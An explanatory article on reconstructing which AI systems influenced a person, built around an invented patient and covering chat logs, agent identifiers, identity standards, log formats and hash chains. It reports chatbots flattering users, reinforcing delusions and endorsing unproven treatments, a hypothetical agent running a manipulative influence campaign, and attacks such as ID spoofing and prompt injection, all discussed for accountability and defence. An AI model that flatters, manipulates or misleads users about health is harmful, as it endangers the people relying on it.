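# Reconstructing which AI systems influenced a person: identifiers, interaction logs and provenance records

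## What an investigator has to reconstruct, and who holds the pieces

People now get information about their health, money and politics from chatbots, AI-written summaries in search results, and posts by automated accounts. When someone later makes a harmful decision, relatives, doctors, regulators or a court may want to know which of these systems told the person what, and whether it made any difference. The evidence is spread across the logs of the companies that run the systems, the person's phone, public platforms, and friends' messages. Reconstructing AI influence means collecting those pieces afterwards, matching each to the system that produced it, and judging what they prove. A system's provider is the company that runs it for users and holds the logs of its use, whether or not that company developed the underlying model.

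### Mira, an invented case

Mira, an invented patient, comes to believe over 18 months that a supplement can replace her medical treatment. In that time she uses three chatbots from different providers. Provider A deletes chats after 30 days, provider B deletes them after six months, and provider C keeps them. She also reads the AI-written summaries in her search results. On a forum, she argues about the supplement with an account run by an AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as browsing or posting, with little human direction. A friend also pastes answers from a chatbot into private messages to her.

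Mira's habits are fairly ordinary. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives shares for seven products, from 44% of adults for ChatGPT down to 3% for Character.ai. These add up to 116%, or a little over two chatbots per user. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found higher use among 170 active users, of whom 82.4% used at least two chatbots and 52.9% at least three. The study recruited mostly through Reddit and professional networks, though, so using three chatbots, as Mira does, is probably less typical of the public than its figures suggest. Health is a common subject. In Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of Americans reported using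 chatbots for at least one of eight health or medical reasons. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, as the first result that 2.5 billion monthly users now see.

Suppose an investigator starts work on the last day of the eighteenth month. Provider A can produce one month of chats, provider B six months, and provider C all eighteen. If the conversation that mattered most took place on chatbot A in the third month, it survives only if Mira saved it.

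### Exposure, source and effect

The investigator has to establish what reached Mira (exposure), which system produced it (source), and whether it changed what she believed (effect). In real cases, answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, even though a good log of one conversation seems to answer all three.

Mira's phone holds the friend's messages, with the pasted words and the date they arrived, so exposure is about as well documented as it ever gets. The source is still unknown, because the words could have come from any chatbot, in reply to a question that Mira never saw. The friend may also have cut a warning from the end.

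In a case from 2025, doctors knew which AI product a patient had used but did not have his conversation log. The 60-year-old man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and he had bromism, a now rare poisoning that can cause paranoia and hallucinations. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that his doctors inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but would never know with certainty what he had read. When they put the question to ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning.

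That experiment was sensible, but it shows only that the system could produce such an answer. It does not recover the answer the man got because, as the doctors noted, each reply builds on the inputs before it. In response to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to terms of use under which nobody should rely on the output in place of professional advice. Those terms bear on responsibility but don't help establish what ChatGPT told him.

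Even when a chat log survives, it does not settle whether the chatbot influenced the person. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died after coming off her seizure medication, sued OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, citing the New York Times, reports that her chat logs contain at least 158 occasions on which she raised worries about lowering her dose. The chatbot sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional, but in many chats it did not. An investigator could not make that count from a few screenshots, which could be selected to support either side. The complaint identifies the model as GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

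So it is unusually clear what reached her and where it came from. But she had also lost her job, needed another by mid-February to stay in the country, and feared that the drug was slowing her thinking. A defendant can argue that those pressures would have led her to the same decision. The family's allegation that the chatbot itself drew up the day-by-day schedule, which no physician had approved, is a strong reply. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when IBTimes UK reported the suit. The log can establish the order of events, but it contains no record of what she would have done without the chatbot. The effect question depends on that, because its usual measure, the probability of causation, is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the exposure.

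Clinicians face the same difficulty. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on excerpts from a patient's chats, in which the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Because the psychosis was substance-induced, it is defensible to say that the chatbot reinforced his delusions, but saying that it caused them would be a much bigger claim.

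### Who sees what

In Mira's case no party can see the whole.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | The chats still in her accounts, her friend's messages, whatever else she saved or remembers | The chatbots' hidden instructions; who runs the forum account |
| Provider A | The last 30 days of her chats with A | Her earlier chats with A; everything outside A |
| Provider B | The last six months of her chats with B | Her earlier chats with B; everything outside B |
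| Provider C | All 18 months of her chats with C | Everything outside C |
| Search company | Her queries and, if it stores them, the summaries it displayed | Whether she read or believed them |
| Forum platform | The posts, their times and the account details | Which model wrote the agent's posts, and on whose instructions |
| The agent's operator and provider | The agent's instructions and activity | Who Mira is, and what else she was reading |
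| Friend | The original question, the full answer, any cuts before pasting | Mira's own chats |

The forum row is the least familiar. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that plan, act and observe the outcome in a loop, and that sometimes deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet. Failures there can lie beyond any single organisation's controls. The report mostly covers agents dealing with other agents, but it also discusses why it is becoming less safe to assume that a human is on the other side of an exchange, as Mira did every time she replied.

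Mira saw the search summaries, but she could not tell from them alone whether they contradicted their sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims against the sources the summaries cited and found that 2,609, about 2.7%, directly conflicted with them. The investigator cannot reliably repeat this check by opening the cited pages later. Some pages had changed in the hours or days before the study's crawler reached them, so a claim that may have been correct at the time looked wrong. The examples were weather and school closures. Health pages presumably change more slowly, but they may still have changed in 18 months. The investigator also needs to know which answer Mira read on the results page, because one page can give two that disagree. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 322 baby-care and pregnancy queries for which Google displayed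 both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, an extract in a box on the same page. The two answers were inconsistent in 32.3% of the pairs.

A transcript is the part of an exchange that Mira saw. Her screenshots of chatbot B would preserve the wording, and perhaps the date, of chats that provider B has since deleted. A transcript usually leaves out the provider's hidden instructions, the model version, and any memory, meaning information about Mira that the chatbot stored and used in later sessions. The investigator needs the interaction log, the provider's time-stamped record of inputs, outputs and system events, to recover those details. If chatbot C warned Mira against the supplement in the sixth month and praised it in the seventh, the investigator might learn from the log that the provider had changed the model between those conversations, or that the chatbot had retrieved a stored note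 about her distrust of doctors.

Neither record helps much with the forum until someone knows whose log to ask for. An agent identifier could connect the account's posts to a provider. It is a unique string that refers to one agent or to one instance, which is a running copy of a system with its own user and history, roughly a chat session. A provenance record would help with the friend's messages, because it describes where a piece of content came from and what happened to it on the way to the reader. It could identify the chatbot and reveal the missing warning. The investigator tries to use all these to assemble an exposure record, a dated list of the AI-generated content that reached Mira by any route. Nobody holds a ready-made one in her case.

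Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, that accountability depends on traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct the actors, data, model versions and context behind an agent's output. They observe that another actor may control the logs a reviewer needs. They also warn that logging user identifiers and keeping content for later review can itself amount to surveillance. A complete exposure record for Mira would help an investigator, but it would also help anyone who wanted to exploit her, because it would reveal her illness, her doubts about her doctor and her arguments with strangers.

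### Influence without a harmful message

Suppose the investigator gets everything anyway, and reads through it for the message that changed Mira's mind. There may be no such message.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 paper on chatbots and mental health, reports that clinicians see a minority of users drift over days or weeks toward strongly questionable convictions. It also lists less obvious harms, such as disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, that can develop without any overtly unsafe text. These findings are clinical impressions and survey associations, so they provide little evidence of how often such harms occur. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) compare chatbots with social media feeds to explain how these harms could happen.

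Li and colleagues compare feeds and chatbots as feedback loops. A feed records clicks, follows and the time a user spends on a post, estimates the user's interests, and uses that estimate to rank existing posts. The user's reaction then alters the next ranking. A chatbot has richer information because people tell it what they fear and want, and it can ask for more. It then writes new text to address the objection the user has just raised. If memory is on, what it picks up in one session can shape the next, and a general-purpose assistant can carry an inference from a chat about work into one about health. Li and colleagues suspect that these features tie each reply more closely to the user's last reaction than is possible with a feed. They present this as a hypothesis about design and do not measure and compare the effects.

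Social media research gives a reason to judge messages together rather than singly. Every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow. People also choose content that suits their views, and that content shifts their views and so their next choices. Mira's question in the tenth month may likewise be partly a product of the answer she got in the ninth. An investigator who treats each of her prompts as independent will underestimate the chatbot's influence, but attributing them all to the chatbot would be equally wrong, since she brought her own doubts to the first session.

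The individual replies might resemble those in a BMJ Open study that put deliberately leading health questions to five popular chatbots. Its reviewers rated 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to NDTV's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Often Recommend Problematic Cancer Treatments*. According to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*, the 49.6% covers five topics, not just cancer as NDTV presents it, and around 75% of the cancer answers were unproblematic. When the researchers asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, the chatbots warned that the alternatives are unproven but then gave them the same consideration as chemotherapy. A reviewer who checks one such answer will find the warning, but Mira might read forty answers that give the alternatives this equal consideration.

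Chatbots' tendency to agree with users adds to this. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a review, cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree too readily, validated users' opinions almost 50% more than human judges of the same situations did. Users trusted the chatbots more as a result. The review also cites evidence that people resist unwelcome views less when they come from a chatbot, because they see it as less biased than a human source. This could have helped Mira if one of her chatbots had consistently argued for the treatment.

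None of this shows that repeated AI use is harmful in itself. Li and colleagues say plainly that their comparison only identifies mechanisms to investigate, and repetition can also teach and support people. The experiments they cite had mixed results. In one, three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In another, which lasted four weeks, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use they assigned. Heavier users did fare worse, but participants had chosen how much to use the chatbot, so unhappiness may have led them to use it more. A long interaction log is therefore no evidence against a provider. The investigator has to name a specific bad outcome, here Mira's false belief about her treatment, and then ask what the sequence of exchanges contributed to it.

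The kind of influence matters too. Influence is any part that an exposure plays in what a person comes to believe or do, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion is influence through reasons or appeals that the person can recognise and weigh. Manipulation, as Li and colleagues define it, exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose, and so undermines the person's own choice. Mira's screenshots will often not be enough to tell the two apart. A hobbyist's forum agent, set up to debate nutrition, could post the same paragraph as a supplement seller's agent, set up to find doubtful patients. The difference would be in their instructions, which Mira never saw and the forum does not hold.

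## Giving AI systems identifiers that an investigator can use

The forum agent's instructions should be in the log of whichever provider ran it. To request that log, an investigator needs to know which provider it was and which of its many sessions wrote the posts, but the forum account name reveals neither. Disclosure rules such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act don't solve this problem. As Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *IDs for AI Systems*, people may learn that they are dealing with an AI system and still not know which one.

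They propose giving each instance an ID, so that other people can tell one chat session or running agent from all others. The idea developed from a preliminary discussion in *Visibility into AI Agents*, which several of the same researchers published in February 2024.

An ID here is a container for an instance's identifier and attributes. Attributes are any information about the instance, such as the provider's name or a record of past incidents, and the ID can hold them or link to them. Chan and colleagues compare this to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747, which a regulator can use to look up that plane's maintenance history and facts that apply to every 747. An investigator learns very little from the identifier alone, but a provider can search its logs for it.

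### What the identifier adds

The simplest form that Chan and colleagues consider is `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The part before the colon is the same for every instance of a system, and the part after it is unique to one instance. A provider could add the instance's start time.

If the provider changes the underlying model, the system identifier should change too. ChatGPT running on GPT-4 counts as a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. If the man with bromism had saved such an identifier, his doctors would have known which of the two he used. If chatbot C went from warning Mira to praising the supplement because its model had changed, an investigator could tell from two saved identifiers with different first halves, before the provider handed over anything.

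Several existing identifiers are not enough for this. An API token is a key that software presents to an online service when it makes a request. It identifies a user or device only to that service, so if the agent that argued with Mira also posted on a second forum, the two forums would have no common string to compare. A token is also weak evidence of who used it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that static API keys do not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains a key can use it. An agent could write its own name into each request, but an impostor could write the same name.

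An IP address, the network address that a request comes from, is useful because police can ask an internet company who was using it. Chan and colleagues concede that in their example of AI scam calls, IDs might only save investigators time, not let them do anything they couldn't do before. But if an agent runs in a provider's data centre, the IP address will probably lead only to the provider.

User accounts separate one user's activity from another's. Mira's account with chatbot C covers eighteen months of conversations, so the account name does not identify the conversation that mattered. One operator could likewise run hundreds of agents from a single account. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider places in generated text so that a detector can recognise its source. Chan and colleagues treat watermarks as showing only that AI produced the content, not which system did, although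 a provider could include an ID in one.

### When a chat becomes a new instance

What counts as one instance is clear enough until somebody copies, edits or combines its history. Chan and colleagues make tentative suggestions for those cases.

| What the user does | What happens to the ID |
|---|---|
| Opens a new chat | The provider issues a new identifier |
| Reloads a saved chat | The chat keeps its identifier, or gets a new one linked to the old |
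| Regenerates a reply and continues from both versions | Each branch gets its own ID, linked to the common ancestor |
| Fine-tunes a model, that is, trains it further on chosen data | The result gets a new system identifier, linked to the original system's |
| Combines several instances into one composite system | The composite gets a new ID, linked to the IDs of its parts |

The rule for regenerated replies could matter a lot in a case like Mira's. Suppose she asks whether she can stop her treatment, gets a firm warning, regenerates the reply, and continues from the second one because she likes it better. An investigator who reads only that branch will conclude that the chatbot never warned her. The investigator can use the link to the common ancestor to find the other branch, which contains evidence that she saw the warning and passed over it.

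Chan and colleagues leave memory out of their working definition of an instance, and they treat separate instances as causally independent unless the instances interact or affect something they share, such as a bank account. A chatbot that stores a note about Mira's distrust of doctors in one chat and uses it in another breaks that independence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does include memory in its definition of an agent instance, along with the tools available to the agent. But an investigator who knows that a note was in memory still has to find out where it came from. Linking each stored note to the ID of the chat that produced it would show its source.

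Providers can't detect every new instance. A user can write a program that sends questions to two chatbots and merges the answers, and each provider will see an ordinary session. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new chat, which leaves no link between the two. A provider could look for such copies by comparing the inputs of a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this more invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

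### What to attach, who may read it, and for how long

The attributes can describe an instance's behaviour (such as past incidents), its properties (such as test results), its context (such as its system prompt, the hidden instructions it runs under) and its relationships to other instances. They can also vary in scope, so a record of incidents might cover one instance, all instances of one user, or every version of GPT-4.

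For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest including only a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents associated with that system, and the IDs of its ancestors and descendants. This list is sensible for someone deciding whether to deal with an agent, but it omits the system prompt, which Mira's investigator most wants because it would distinguish the hobbyist's debating agent from the supplement seller's. They do list the prompt as a possible attribute, but note that it can mix private details about the user with facts that other people need. It seems better to leave the prompt in the provider's log and use the ID to find it there. Chan and colleagues would attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure.

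In their design, whoever interacts with an instance receives its ID directly. A chatbot user could open it from an icon in the chat window, and an online service would receive it as part of each request. Auditors and regulators would get it later, from records or from someone who had received it.

On the forum, the agent talks to Mira, but its software connects to the forum's software, so the forum receives the ID rather than Mira. For a nearly identical case, Chan and colleagues recommend that whoever builds the posting tool work with the social media company to attach the ID as metadata, which readers could open through a visible icon. If the company does not cooperate, the ID helps the forum but not Mira. Similarly, if one company builds a health chatbot on another's model, Mira will see only the chatbot company's brand unless that company passes on the original ID.

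In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues describe identity binding, which means checking who is legally responsible for an agent and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to number plates, which connect a car to its driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties rather than to every reader. Mira would then see that a real person was responsible for the forum agent, and a court could learn that the person sold supplements.

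Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should stay readable after its instance stops, though they mention storage limits and the periods for which financial institutions must keep records. For an investigator, the answer depends on how long the matching log is kept. If Mira saved an ID from chatbot A in the third month, it would still identify the system in the eighteenth, but provider A deleted the conversation long before then. In the forum's case, the agent's provider might keep the full log for years, but the log would be no use if the forum had discarded the ID that leads to it.

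However, long-lived IDs put ordinary users' privacy at risk. Websites could record which IDs they have dealt with, much as they use cookies to follow people from site to site. If Mira's personal assistant kept the same ID for a year while it visited a pharmacy, a clinic and a supplement shop, anyone who compared those visits could work out that she was ill and having doubts. Chan and colleagues add that advertisers and political actors might then try to steer particular people's assistants, for instance by feeding them prompts. Hackers could also steal the provider's own table connecting IDs to accounts, and governments could demand it.

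Issuing a new ID for each session would make tracking harder, but unless the sessions could be linked, it would also hide the patterns that an investigator looks for. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources on standards and technology, describe this conflict as unresolved. Useful forensic logs have to connect events across agents and over time, but privacy requires breaking those connections. They found no framework that provides both useful logs and privacy.

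Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials of agent IDs, and consider IDs most warranted when a system makes financial transactions or contacts humans. An agent that argues with strangers on a forum clearly falls into the second group. The case for IDs is weaker for Mira's private chats with A, B and C, because an investigator can already use her account and the date to find the right log, if it still exists.

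### Following a campaign from one agent to the next

Links between ancestor and descendant instances help an investigator most when one person sets many agents to work. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign. The instance creates many descendants, each targeting one person. If each descendant's ID links to the original instance's ID, an investigator can start from any one target and trace the campaign back to the original instance.

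Suppose the account that argued with Mira was one of 500 such descendants. Its posts to her might read as a polite and rather dull discussion of nutrition. Its own instructions might be only to be friendly and keep the conversation going. The ancestor's log would contain the plan to find patients with doubts about their treatment, and might also contain the list of targets. Those records would give the investigator good evidence of manipulation, which Mira's thread could not provide.

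The scam-call example extends this across companies. An agent creates sub-agents with several providers, and each one makes calls through a telephone service. The telephone company stores the sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, police take the IDs to the providers, with a warrant if they need one, and follow the links up to the agent and user behind the calls. This works only if the telephone company refuses to connect agents that present no ID, because otherwise the scammer can choose providers that don't issue them.

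Current technology falls well short of this. Otsuka and colleagues report that when one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised which agent to take the final action. Companies' logs may not match either, because no standard requires them to be consistent or even to use compatible formats. The links also record only copying that a provider can see. If a supplement seller pasted the same instructions into 500 new chats by hand, the 500 instances would have no common ancestor.

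### Checking that an ID is genuine

An ID that anyone can forge is worse than no ID because it can lead an investigator to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues consider three kinds of attack and name an existing technology that could defend against each.

An attacker tampers with an ID by altering it on its way from its author, usually the provider, to the recipient. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, already guards against this for chatbots and similar assistants.

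In ID spoofing, the attacker makes up an ID and claims that a provider issued it. A provider can prevent this by digitally signing its IDs. The recipient checks the signature against the provider's public key, and a trusted third party can confirm that the key belongs to that provider.

Instance spoofing is subtler, because the ID is real. The supplement seller might copy an ID from a hospital's chatbot and attach it to his own agent's posts. The signature on the ID would still be valid. Providers could defend against this by binding the ID to the words that the instance produced, using C2PA, a technical standard for signed provenance records. The seller's posts would then fail the check, because the hospital's provider never signed them.

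These defences can show that a certain instance wrote certain words, but not whose wishes it was carrying out. An owner might lend an ID to someone else, and every signature would still be valid. Chan and colleagues suggest that owners may hesitate to lend one, since a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. An attacker can also take over an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the agent's credentials remain valid throughout. They also describe an operator who runs hundreds of copies of one agent, all presenting the same credential. Tying the credential to secure hardware makes this harder but does not rule it out.

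In all these situations, the investigator could follow a genuine ID to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to expose a flaw in the ID system, and that IDs should probably not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. The investigator can also compare the posts with the interaction log for that ID. If the provider's log contains the same words at the same times, a copied ID is unlikely, but lending and hijacking are still possible. This check works only if the log is complete and outsiders can read it.

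The attributes attached to a secure ID can also be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the GPT-4 system card. An investigator who followed an ID to that card would have found an authentic description of an earlier version.

### Who the standards are for

Agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, as Chan and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, so the IDs depend heavily on shared standards. By late 2026 several organisations were working on these. Most of the work would help a company find out which agent had entered its systems, but would be much less useful to a person whom an agent had talked to.

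*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February concept paper, proposes a NIST project to show how businesses could identify AI agents, limit what they may do, and link their actions to an identity in the logs. The project would concentrate on use inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. It would exclude systems that consist only of a language model and its training data, and systems that only look up documents before answering. Such a project could help an employer find out which agent had opened a patient's file. It would not at first cover Mira's forum agent, which is an external agent from an untrusted source, and it would probably exclude her AI search summaries because they come from a system that only looks up documents.

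The paper drew more than 600 responses, some of which asked NIST to widen its scope. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, asked NIST to consider consumer uses alongside the enterprise work or soon after it. It also recommended that a verified human or organisation sponsor every deployed agent. Persona has a commercial interest in that rule, but the rule is also the one that would help Mira most. Astral (2026), in *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, asked NIST to include decentralised identifiers, which let an agent carry signed credentials without relying on one central identity provider.

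In its August post, NIST acknowledged that consumer settings are harder, because a company has little or no control over the identity of an outsider's agent and may not be able to tell it from a human if the user has given it their password. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity that others can trace to whoever launched it. They also call for a tamper-evident record of its actions, so that people can detect later changes. NIST accepts that current standards do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide.

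That is real progress from Mira's point of view, though "consumer" may not mean what she would hope. The August post gives the example of an agent that buys things for its user on Amazon. There the agent's user and the shop both benefit from proper identification. A stranger whom the agent tries to persuade is in a different position, and it isn't clear that the demonstrations will include one. In mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

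The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services, has worked on agents that act for a user. Otsuka and colleagues explain its "on behalf of" method, in which a service receives a token that names the user and the agent separately. At present an agent often reuses its owner's token, so the service's records look as if the owner did everything in person. If Mira's forum required the new tokens, it would know which agent had posted and for whom, but she would still depend on the forum to tell her or her investigator. The foundation acknowledges that this work is at an early stage. In its March 2026 reply to a separate NIST request, OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between what people expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

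Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, give more technical detail. One, known as AIMS, would give each running agent a short-lived certificate after checking the program that requests it, and would link the agent to a human or organisational owner. This could let an investigator trace the agent to a responsible person. However, AIMS is an individual submission, and Otsuka and colleagues report that its security section still read "TODO Security" in April 2026. The other, *Agent Identity Registry* (May 2026), proposes a register that no single organisation would control. Agents with secure hardware would get the highest trust level, and agents that exist only as software could enrol at a lower one.

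The lower level matters for self-hosted models, which people run on their own computers or rented machines, because no provider is there to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, the non-profit service that automated security certificates for websites, so that a hobbyist could get an ID easily. An honest hobbyist might well do so, but a supplement seller looking for doubtful patients would not unless the forum made it harder for agents without an ID to take part. Chan and colleagues propose slowing such agents down while still letting them in. Otsuka and colleagues argue that blocking every agent without approved credentials also excludes legitimate users who lack resources, and that these users then move to channels where nobody keeps a log.

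Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, specifications and guidelines in their April survey, and found that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity, from enrolment to accountability for what the agent does. They rated only one, a system for giving certificates to running programs, as ready for production use, and it does not cover what an agent is allowed to do. They also cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, even the company that owns them may be unable to tell which agent did what.

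Of the rules in their survey, China's labelling law comes closest to helping a reader like Mira. Since September 2025, it has required generated content to carry machine-readable metadata that attributes it to the system that produced it. An investigator could use this metadata, which is roughly the first half of the identifier, to determine which provider to approach, but the provider would still have to find the session.

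For now, Mira's investigator should expect the forum agent to have no usable ID. If the agent is still posting, the forum could place a distinctive signal, called a canary, in the thread for the agent to read, and ask likely providers to search their logs for it.

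## Writing interaction logs that others can read and check

If provider C finds the right session, how much an investigator can learn from it depends on what the provider chose to record at the time, probably months before anyone knew the conversation would matter.

### What the log has to contain

| Field | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Time of each message | Did chatbot C praise the supplement before or after Mira skipped her first appointment? |
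| Session identifier | Which earlier messages was the chatbot working from when it replied? |
| Model version | Did the provider change the model between the warning and the praise? |
| Hidden instructions | Had the company told the chatbot to promote supplements? |
| Memory retrieved | Did the chatbot have the note about her distrust of doctors in front of it? |
| User input | Who first suggested stopping the treatment, Mira or the chatbot? |
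| Output as displayed | Did the warning appear on her screen? |
| Regenerated and edited messages | Did she get a warning first and then ask again? |
| Sources consulted | Did the chatbot make the claim up or repeat it from a web page? |

The text the model produced can differ from the text Mira saw. She might press the stop button after the first paragraph of a reply that has a warning in its third, or a safety filter might replace an answer after the model has written it. If the provider logs only the model's output, the log may contain a warning she never saw, and a court could take the log as proof that she ignored it.

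The model version also doesn't fully describe a chatbot. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that operators also record the versions of an agent's tools and of the controls around the model. For a chatbot, those controls would include the safety filter.

The investigator needs the chatbot's memory note as it stood on the day in question. If the provider stores only the latest version, an investigator in month eighteen will read a note that the chatbot may have rewritten several times since month seven. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes documented memory updates among the requirements for accountability. The paper is concerned with power grids and vehicles, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots.

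A blank field in a log is ambiguous. If the memory field is blank, either the chatbot used no memory or the provider didn't record it. Zhao gives a similar example of an invented firm that has lost an hour of its approval records. An approval may have been given during that hour even though no record of it survives, so the right verdict is "undecidable". A provider can avoid some of this ambiguity by writing "none" whenever the chatbot retrieved nothing.

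### A common format for conversations

Even if all three of Mira's providers recorded every field, they would probably name and arrange them differently. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one format into which any vendor could translate its logs. Its authors submitted the draft to the IETF in February and a second version, with much the same data definitions, on 31 August. At an IETF meeting, they said the format would fill a gap because the IETF had no standard for such records, but it is still only a proposal.

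Each record names the session, the model and the model's provider, followed by an ordered list of entries. There are five types:

- A message is something that the user or the assistant wrote.
- A tool call holds the name of a tool, such as web search, and what the agent asked it to do.
- A tool result holds what came back. If chatbot C read a supplement seller's page, the investigator could read the text it received that day, even if the seller has since changed the page.
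- A reasoning entry holds the model's intermediate working, where the provider makes that available.
- A system event covers things outside the dialogue, such as the start of a session or a change in permissions.

Each message can have a `parent-id` that points to the message it follows, so both versions of a regenerated reply point to the same question. A separate field, `children`, nests one entry inside another, so a log can record a web search inside the reply that used it.

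Here is an invented entry for chatbot C's reply to Mira in the seventh month:

```json
{
  "type": "assistant",
  "id": "c7-0042",
  "parent-id": "c7-0041",
  "timestamp": "2025-11-14T21:07:32Z",
  "model-id": "chatbot-c-2025-11",
  "content": "Many people do well on the supplement alone.",
  "memory-used": "Note 17: user distrusts doctors",
  "displayed": "complete"
}
```

The last two fields are additions. The draft has no dedicated field for retrieved memory or for what appeared on the screen, though vendors can add their own fields. It also has no message type for hidden instructions, because a message can come only from the user or the assistant. Birkholz and colleagues suggest logging changes to those instructions as system events. The draft has detailed fields for the code repository an agent worked in and the lines it changed, which are useful to programmers but not to Mira.

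A bigger weakness is that the format requires so little. In a message entry, only `type` is required, while the time and text are optional. A provider could therefore hand over a valid record from which an investigator would learn almost nothing.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the process that produced its actions. A reasoning entry about Mira's distrust of doctors would therefore be only a clue to why the chatbot praised the supplement. Some providers also encrypt the reasoning, so an auditor needs their cooperation to read it.

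*vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes storing this record in the same container as the conversation that people saw. The container, vCon, is a draft IETF format for conversations, with fields for the participants, their consent and a signature. An investigator could use one file to compare Mira's transcript with the tool calls behind it. Before sharing the file, the custodian could remove a single sensitive reasoning entry and leave the rest in place.

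### Detecting changes with hashes and signatures

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log since the conversation. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly write a different text that matches a given fingerprint.

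In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both its own text and the fingerprint before it. With *H* for the hash function and *e* for the entries:

```
h1 = H(e1)
h2 = H(e2, h1)
h3 = H(e3, h2)
```

Take three entries from Mira's session. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened (the common SHA-256 function gives 64 characters).

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
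|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira asks whether the supplement can replace her treatment | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Chatbot C replies that many people do well on it alone | 7c1e | b9d2 |
| 3 | Mira writes that she will cancel Thursday's appointment | b9d2 | 05aa |

After Mira's family complains, an employee adds "but ask your doctor first" to entry 2. The entry's fingerprint changes to 41f7, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b9d2. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

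The employee can fix that by putting 41f7 into entry 3, but this changes entry 3's fingerprint from 05aa to, say, e630. A computer can make the whole repair quickly, even in a log with three million entries. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody has a trustworthy copy of 05aa.

One way to protect that number from changes is for the provider to add a digital signature, signing 05aa with its private key. A hacker who alters the log would then have to steal that key to produce a valid signature for e630. But the provider has the key, so it can rewrite the chain and sign it again, and Mira's family would worry more about the provider than about a hacker.

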